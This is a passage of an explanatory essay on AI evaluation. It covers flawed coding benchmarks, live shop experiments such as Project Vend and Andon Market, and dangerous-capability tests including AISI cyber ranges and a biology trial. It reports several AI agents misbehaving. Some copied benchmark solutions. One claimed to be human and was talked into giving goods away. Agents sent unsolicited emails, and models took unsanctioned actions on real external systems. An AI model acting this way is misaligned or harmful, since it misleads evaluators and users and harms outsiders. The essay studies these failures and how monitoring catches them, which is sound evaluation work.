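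The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which mention a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. As well as lowering every score, a grader that rejects correct work therefore gives an advantage to models that have memorised the original solution.

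OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

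By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the suite. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes could explain many of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

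OpenAI has a commercial interest in how these benchmarks rate its models. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified also started from tasks that a model often failed, a method better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. But its published examples are easy to check, and it had little to gain from recommending SWE-bench Pro and then retracting that advice.

Even sound tests check only part of what makes code acceptable. A patch can fix a bug but be so hard to read or maintain that the project's maintainers reject it, and Kapoor and colleagues consider this a common problem with patches that pass SWE-bench. One response is FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a benchmark listed by Artificial Analysis with 132 coding tasks in real projects. Its grades depend on whether a maintainer would merge the change.

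### How much scrutiny is worth

Careful checking of a few tasks can compensate for small numbers only if the large suite is badly flawed. Suppose an agent can do half of all tasks of some kind, and a share f of the tasks in a very large suite are impossible because of faults. The agent's score will be too low by 0.5f. A small random sample of n flawless tasks has no such bias, but its standard error is 0.5 / √n. The two errors are equal when

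n = 1 / f²

| Share of impossible tasks in the large suite | Number of flawless tasks with the same typical error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 400 |
| 16% | 39 |
| 30% | 11 |
| 71% | 2 |

A dozen flawless tasks would therefore be better than an enormous suite in which 30% of the tasks are impossible, but two flawless tasks would be better only if more than 71% of the suite's tasks were impossible. This comparison favors the small sample, because experimenters seldom choose their few tasks at random and even carefully checked tasks are seldom flawless. SWE-bench Verified had flawed problems even though three engineers had reviewed each one. The comparison also underrates the large suite, because errors from tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient partly cancel out in an average.

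Faulty tasks distort scores more than rankings, as does any bias that two agents share. If two agents can do 60% and 50% of the sound tasks, and 30% of the suite is impossible for both, they score 42% and 35%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but the better agent still comes first. The ranking can be wrong, however, if the weaker agent has memorised solutions to the impossible tasks.

An evaluator can find out whether a large suite is sound by checking a random sample of its tasks. If experts examine 50 tasks and find 15 faulty, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty tasks in the suite is 18% to 45%, which is precise enough to show that the suite needs repair. With five reviewers per task, this sample would take 250 reviews, compared with 1,430 for the 286 tasks that OpenAI's filter flagged in SWE-bench Pro. AI agents can now do some of this work, although they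 found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did in OpenAI's audit.

Close reading could also help a developer improve the next agent, a benefit the formula ignores. A score of 1 out of 6 would not have shown that the agent gave up on its best ideas within a day. But a reader's mistake matters more when there are few tasks. When engineers and AI agents reviewed SWE-bench Pro, their totals differed by 49 tasks, or 7% of the suite. In the research experiment, one mistaken rejection would have been half of the main result, so a second, independent expert for each paper would probably be a better use of money than a longer run.

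## Running tasks that have real effects

Evaluators can repair a broken benchmark task and run it again, but not when the task has live effects, because customers have already paid, suppliers have shipped the goods, and strangers have read the agent's emails. A live test shows how an agent handles real conditions, but it is harder to repeat, and the agent's mistakes can harm people.

### Tests that can't be reset

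In τ-bench, every agent starts with the same database and the same customer. A real shop has different customers each day, and some remember which tricks worked the day before, so repeating a task there a year later is a different test. The later agent may also succeed only because it found an account of an earlier attempt online, as Kapoor and colleagues warn.

Publicity about a test can also reach the agent and change the conditions it works under. When users of the forum Hacker News doubted that an agent was really running a San Francisco store, Andon Market published a reply in the agent's name, *On Running a Real Business*.

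Suppose an agent sold 10 items a day last year and its successor sells 16 a day this year. The change has three parts:

change in score = effect of the new agent + effect of changed surroundings + chance

If the evaluator also runs the old agent this year and it sells 13 a day, about half of the improvement probably came from changes in the surroundings. This comparison works only if the old model is still available and the two agents don't compete for the same customers.

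Running several versions at once avoids the problem of changing conditions. The French article *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic had Claude negotiate sales between its employees. The 69 participants made 186 deals worth about $4,000, or about $21 each, with no human intervention. Anthropic ran four versions of the marketplace in parallel and found a large gap in performance, which participants could not detect. A test can therefore include many tasks with real effects when little depends on each one.

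### An office shop

Project Vend, run by Anthropic and Andon Labs, is the best-documented long test with real effects. In its first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack.

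Part of the test was simulated. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Andon Labs staff also restocked the fridge. The customers, goods and money were real, but the agent never had to deal with an unfamiliar supplier who delivered late or sent the wrong goods.

The shop lost money. Claudius turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. When one pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It claimed to be a person for two days and promised to wear a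 blue blazer while delivering orders.

Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a more successful second phase. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could now see what each item had cost, research suppliers in a browser and collect payment before ordering. It still had no way to pay for purchases itself, so a person checked every one. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

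Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the new agent, and gives more credit to a rule that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

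People could still manipulate the shop's agents. Claudius accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a vote on the chief executive's name and announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to run the business. The overseers had to take back control. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When Anthropic's staff grew tired of trying to trick the agent, the company invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to try. Kapoor and colleagues report that the journalists got it to give away all its products.

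### A store with rent and wages

Andon Market, a San Francisco store that opened in April 2026, is the project's third phase, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the goods, hired contractors, interviewed job applicants and scheduled two employees. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, SFist (2026) reported.

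| | Office shop, first phase | Office shops, second phase | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first, Claude Fable 5 by July |
| The agent's work | Stock, prices and customer requests | The same, with better research tools and two more agents | Stock, prices, hiring, shifts and contractors |
| Work people kept | Restocking and acting as wholesaler | Deliveries and approval of purchases | Legal employment, pay and review of a dismissal |
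| Financial result | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks | Nearly 40% of the budget gone in five months |

After five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the store's revenue at about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid Anthropic to use its models. Revenue averaged about $130 a day. Luna estimated that the store needed about $500 a day to break even, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

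The store probably lost more than the $40,000 missing from its balance. If it took in $20,000 and its balance fell by just under $40,000, it spent just under $60,000. Five months' rent and the model's fees come to $57,500, which leaves almost nothing for stock, fittings and wages, so Andon Labs probably pays some of the store's costs from another account.

Luna was also not responsible for all of the store's losses. Andon Labs had chosen the premises, where rent alone was nearly twice the store's revenue, and its founders did not expect a profit. But Luna did make some poor commercial decisions, such as asking $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

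The results also depend on when they are measured. Andon Labs has another agent, Mona, running a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered its first two weeks. According to the Vietnamese site Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), the café was still unprofitable by November, and Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food because some had gone to waste. A barista said that customers who came in for lunch walked straight out again. A two-week test would have missed these problems.

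### What one shop can show

Project Vend is good evidence against the claim that these agents could safely run a shop unsupervised, because one successful swindle is enough to refute it. The shops also revealed problems that the evaluators might never have thought to put in a benchmark, such as an illegal onion contract.

The project is much weaker evidence of how much better the models became. Between the first two phases, Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools, and it kept making changes during the second phase. The customers changed too, as they grew bored of asking for discounts. Andon Market then added rent, wages and walk-in customers, so its losses don't show that newer models are worse at running shops. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* quotes co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying the store will always try to use the best model available,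 which means no single model has a full record of running it.

One shop can't show how profitable agent-run shops are on average. Many of the office customers were testing the agent for fun, which probably made the shop's results worse than ordinary customers would have. Andon Market has ordinary customers but only one location, and nobody ran a similar store nearby with a human manager for comparison. That comparison matters because many new shops lose money in their first months whoever manages them.

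Profit is also an incomplete measure of a manager. Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests. An evaluator who looked only at profit would rank a manager that cheated suppliers above an honest one.

A larger sample may come from Pion, a platform that Andon Labs launched in September to let other people run companies with its agents. If Andon Labs published the results of every company, including the failures, evaluators could begin to estimate how often agents make a profit. But the owners would be volunteers who chose their own businesses, and Andon Labs has a commercial interest in the results.

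### Recording human help

All three phases needed human help, and how much credit the agents deserve depends on what kind of help it was.

| Kind of help | Example | Effect on a claim of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A step that outside rules reserve for people | Andon Labs legally employs the store's staff | The agent may be able to do the work, but the business still needs a person |
| Repair of infrastructure | Someone restarts a crashed scaffold | Small if users would rarely have the same fault, large if they often would |
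| Rescue of the agent | Overseers take back control from the supposed chief executive | The agent did not complete that part of the job by itself |

In the iOS app experiment, four of the five interventions were of the first two kinds. Restocking a fridge fits none of the three kinds. It is planned work that a software agent can't do, so the evaluator should include it in the task description and count it as a cost.

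Rescues can be hard to recognise when the helper only asks a question. In August 2026 several articles, including Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), reported that Luna had dismissed a worker who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it for months. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and Andon Labs staff reviewed and carried out the decision. The evidence supports the claim that Luna can apply a policy when someone raises the matter, but not that it can manage attendance.

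A record of interventions would also miss most of the problem, because nobody intervened during the months when Luna did nothing. For a long task, the evaluator should therefore list in advance what a competent person should notice, and check the logs for omissions.

Published accounts also differ on Luna's conduct. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, writes that Luna gave the worker repeated warnings, whereas etailment reports 27 late arrivals without a warning. Both could be true if Luna warned the worker on other occasions. Full logs would settle the question. Hacker News users asked for logs separating human decisions from the agent's, but the only reply was that Luna made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input.

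The share of decisions an agent makes without help can be very misleading. An agent that made 40 decisions a day for 150 days and needed ten rescues would have made 99.8% of its decisions alone, even if one of those rescues kept the company from signing an illegal contract.

The time between rescues is more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent unattended. If rescues occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through t hours without needing one is

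P(no rescue needed) = e^(−λt)

An agent that needs a rescue every 50 hours on average has an 85% chance of working an eight-hour day without one and a 45% chance of working a 40-hour week without one. A short test gives only a rough estimate of this rate. If the evaluator saw three rescues in 150 hours, the exact 95% confidence interval for the average time between rescues would run from about 17 to 242 hours, and the chance of a week without a rescue could be anywhere from 10% to 85%.

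A useful record gives the time of each intervention, who started it, what the person did and what the agent was about to do. Readers who disagree with the evaluator's classification can then redo the count.

### Harm to people outside the test

The customers in Anthropic's office knew about the experiment and mostly enjoyed it. Other tests have affected people who never agreed to take part. In AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025, several agents with their own computers and a shared chat pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity, organising events and attracting newsletter subscribers. Kapoor and colleagues note that the agents attempted to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Each email would have done little harm, but the recipients would have had to spend time on it and gained nothing from the test.

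Tests can also affect outsiders when the evaluator intended no live effects. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A task is sandboxed only if the set-up works as intended. A large suite of sandboxed tasks isn't automatically safer than a single live task, because each run is another chance for an agent to reach real systems through a faulty set-up.

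In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%, with a Wilson interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%). If the rate were exactly 8.2%, an evaluator would have about an 8% chance of seeing such an action in one run and a 57% chance of seeing at least one in ten runs. More runs are therefore more likely to reveal rare misconduct, but they also produce more of it unless the test environment blocks it.

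Anthropic suspended external cybersecurity evaluations for several weeks that summer, then resumed them. A suspension protects outsiders while engineers look for faults, but it also delays evidence about the abilities that made the tests risky. An evaluator could reduce that delay by keeping a fully simulated version of the tests ready for when live tests are on hold.

### Safeguards and the realism they cost

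Isolation protects outsiders best, but it usually removes the most realism. Claudius could not send real emails in the first phase, so it couldn't pester or defraud a wholesaler, but observers also couldn't learn whether it could negotiate with a real one. A partial boundary can preserve more realism, as in the iOS experiment, where the agent worked inside a virtual machine but could still deal with Apple, the outside party whose response mattered most. Someone should test the boundary before the agent starts work, since the breaches that Anthropic disclosed came from faulty configuration.

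Live monitoring changes the task less, as long as nobody has to step in. At Andon Market, an automatic system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch the first, partly because the invented phone number in their own experiment went unnoticed until later. But an alert can't stop an email the agent has already sent, and false alarms take up people's time. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, five of them harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, it would probably catch nearly all of the harmful ones, but people would also have to deal with about 100 false alarms. If the agent were paused for each alarm, the test would no longer measure unattended work.

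It is often better to pause the agent only before steps that nobody can undo, such as payments, dismissals and messages to strangers. This loses little realism if the evaluator records the agent's decision before anyone approves or changes it. The onion contract shows what an agent would have signed, without anyone having to sign it. But the evaluator can't see what would have happened next, including whether the agent would have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal scenario on seven models. A replay lets evaluators compare the models' decisions, but it doesn't show how the worker or the remaining staff would have responded to each.

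Asking for consent can change how people behave. Anthropic's employees knew that Claudius was an AI, and many treated it as a game. According to bzh.life, Luna did not always tell job applicants that they were talking to an AI, so their behaviour was probably more natural. But they were spending time on what they may have thought was an ordinary interview. The added realism doesn't seem worth that, since a real employer using an AI interviewer could also tell applicants. Andon Labs protects the staff better by employing them itself and guaranteeing their pay. This removes the real danger that an agent short of cash might fail to pay its workers, but no sensible experiment would need to preserve that danger.

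Legal protection for evaluators barely reduces the realism of their tests. Kapoor and colleagues want AI developers to offer safe harbours, which are promises not to penalise outside researchers whose safety tests would otherwise break the terms of service. These promises can make risky tests possible, but they cover only the developer's own rules. A developer can't excuse an agent's intrusion into another company's systems, so evaluators still need that company's permission or a boundary that keeps the agent out.

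## Small suites in decisions about dangerous capabilities

A developer about to release a model may need to know whether it could break into a company's network unaided, or help a beginner to produce a virus. An average over hundreds of tasks doesn't show whether the model can do one such harmful thing at all. Realistic tests of these abilities also take a lot of work to build. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, took five months to build and secure one simulated network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Evaluators therefore tend to have only a handful of realistic tasks when someone has to decide whether to release the model.

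### Two ways to be wrong

| | The model has the ability | The model lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator concludes that it has it | The developer adds safeguards in time | False alarm: safeguards delay the release and block legitimate users |
| The evaluator concludes that it lacks it | Missed danger: the developer releases the model without the safeguards it needs | The developer releases the model without needless restrictions |

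The two errors rarely cost the same. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Precautions are worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should take precautions whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. The evaluator then only has to show that the probability is above this threshold, not that the model is dangerous.

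False alarms can also do harm. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so restricting a harmless model would leave some of those flaws unfixed for longer. The evidence needed also depends on the precaution. Weak evidence is enough to justify advising companies to update their software, which does little harm if the alarm is false, but withholding a model from everyone requires much stronger evidence.

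### A simulated network attack

AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges, which are short puzzles in which a hacker must find hidden text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and seldom included the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks for an agent to attack.

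One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, a newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

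The newer version succeeded twice as often, but ten runs of each version are too few to show that it is better. If both had the same chance of success, a difference at least this large would occur more than one time in three (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Decoder reports that a long run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, 80 runs would cost $6,800, so building ranges is probably a bigger obstacle than running them.

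The difference between the versions hardly matters for a decision about danger, because an attacker with a 30% chance on each attempt would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. However, The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while on a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

More runs would also not show how a model performs on other networks. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned that the result didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The warning was sensible, since the May version finished 3 of 10 runs.

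The 32 steps of The Last Ones don't make up for having so few networks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the whole range as a single task, with the steps grouped into nine milestones. An agent that gets stuck on step 10 provides no evidence about the 22 steps that follow. Small improvements at each step also compound. If every step had the same independent chance of success, raising that chance from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the chance of finishing from 30% to 60%.

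Counting steps is still useful as a warning. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps without ever finishing, so the step count showed models getting halfway before any of them completed the attack. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. Three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

### A harder network

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were coming close to completing The Last Ones, The Decoder reports. AISI had already begun building harder ranges, and in December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted route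 for an attacker, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The agents were given only the goal of gaining control of the research systems and had to devise their own methods.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

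| Range | Model | Successful runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
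| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Even if it had made only five attempts, such a clean split between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would have a probability of about 1 in 6,000 by chance, according to Fisher's test. A dozen runs can therefore be plenty for comparing two models on one network, if the difference between them is large enough.

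They can't correct a mistake in the network itself. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The error let them skip breaking in from outside. In a suite of 20 equally weighted networks, a fault in one could change the score by at most five percentage points, but this one affects how to interpret the whole result.

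AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets, better scaffolds or human guidance might improve them. That is reasonable for the range as built, but less so for break-ins at real companies, since AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and provided no human defenders. But many real networks would be easier to attack in one respect, because they contain neglected old systems that Zero Energy lacked.

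The UK's National Cyber Security Centre acted on the result without treating it as proof. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy technology chief, as saying the test doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to fix flaws within hours and take systems offline if they can't be maintained. He said none of this advice was new. Most of it would be worth following even if the danger were smaller than Zero Energy suggested, so a result from one range was enough to justify repeating it.

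### A laboratory trial

In biology, the usual concern is a person following a model's advice, so evaluators have to test people as well as models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

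The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with access to the models, four succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

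Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would succeed. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results were more favourable to the models. People who could use them did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models therefore more likely helped than not, but this analysis carries less weight than the main outcome because the researchers chose it after the trial, when they had seen the low completion rates.

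The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, which is large for a laboratory study, but only five tasks, all from one workflow. With 1,500 participants, they could have measured the effect on growing cells very precisely, but they would still have had only five tasks from which to estimate the effect on a sixth. The choice of tasks matters because the models' help was uneven. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Another workflow might depend much more on one of these skills than the other.

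The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants already had a laboratory and materials and didn't have to combine the steps into one project. But they were also beginners at using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The results are better evidence about ordinary beginners in mid-2025 than about a determined person using a later model.

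### How developers reach a verdict

OpenAI and Anthropic define thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, then judge whether each new model has reached them. OpenAI calls its highest cybersecurity level Critical. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) describes it as the ability to independently develop and carry out new attacks on protected targets. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level but still released it, with stronger safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

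OpenAI reported that the model had by then scored 100% on one of the automated tests, ExploitBench, which measures the ability to exploit software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports that on real software and hardware the model solved 39% of the challenges labelled Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those labelled Elite. No formula converts such percentages into a verdict on whether a model can attack protected targets, so someone has to judge. The Zero Energy result three months later came closer to the definition of Critical, because the agents had only a goal and had to invent their own attack. Anews reports that AISI's researchers said the result supported OpenAI's conclusion. But Zero Energy is only one target,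 and the definition refers to protected targets in general.

Anthropic faced a similar problem when it considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an AI researcher. According to the model's system card, the safety report published with it in February 2026, the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests, so they could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. People who use a model every day notice failures that tests miss, but these participants worked for the company that wanted to release it, and outsiders can't repeat the survey.

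Expert judgement in this field has erred in both directions. AISI's experts underestimated the models when they predicted that Zero Energy would last the year. In biology, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the participants with access to models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate.

### What failures can show

Critics of small suites object that a few failures can't show that a capability is absent. Suppose an evaluator starts with a probability p that a model can carry out some attack, and a capable model would succeed in a share s of its runs. After n failures in a row, the probability is

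p(1 − s)ⁿ / (p(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − p)

If p is 50% and s is 30%, ten failures reduce the probability that the model is capable to about 3%. If a capable model would succeed in only 5% of runs, ten failures reduce that probability only to 37%. The evaluator would then need 58 failures to bring it below 5%, the level at which precautions stop being worthwhile in the earlier example.

One reply is to use upper-bound elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, including by switching off safeguards, so that a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. This conflicts with measuring trends, as AISI's practice shows. In its suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task, compared with up to 100 million on its ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often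 that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but an attacker has no reason to keep to it, so a failure under it is weak evidence that a model isn't dangerous.

Safety precautions also limit how well a test can draw out a model's abilities. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the unsanctioned actions AISI reported in August came from agents that had internet access so that their tools would match an attacker's. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which may have made the models look weaker than they are.

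Another reply is to use easier proxy tasks. If a model can't break into an undefended network, it probably can't break into a defended one, so failing the easier task is better evidence of safety than failing the harder one. This works only if the task is easier for models as well as for people. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium ones and 17% of Hard ones, so failing an Easy challenge was no sign that it would fail a Hard one. Cooling Tower shows a related problem, since the model failed it for reasons that had little to do with industrial equipment. Once models pass a proxy, as they now do with The Last Ones, evaluators can no longer use it to rule out a dangerous capability.

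Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached its High threshold for biology. A month earlier, Anthropic had applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The margin has to allow for the time it takes to build safeguards. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow about 2.4-fold in six months, so a developer that needs six months to prepare should start when models can complete tasks about 40% as long as the dangerous ones. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, so even that allowance might have been too small.

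With a single pass-or-fail task, evaluators cannot set a warning threshold below full success. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, so there was no intermediate success rate to serve as a warning. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If a model succeeded only from inside, that would suggest that models may soon be able to complete the full attack.
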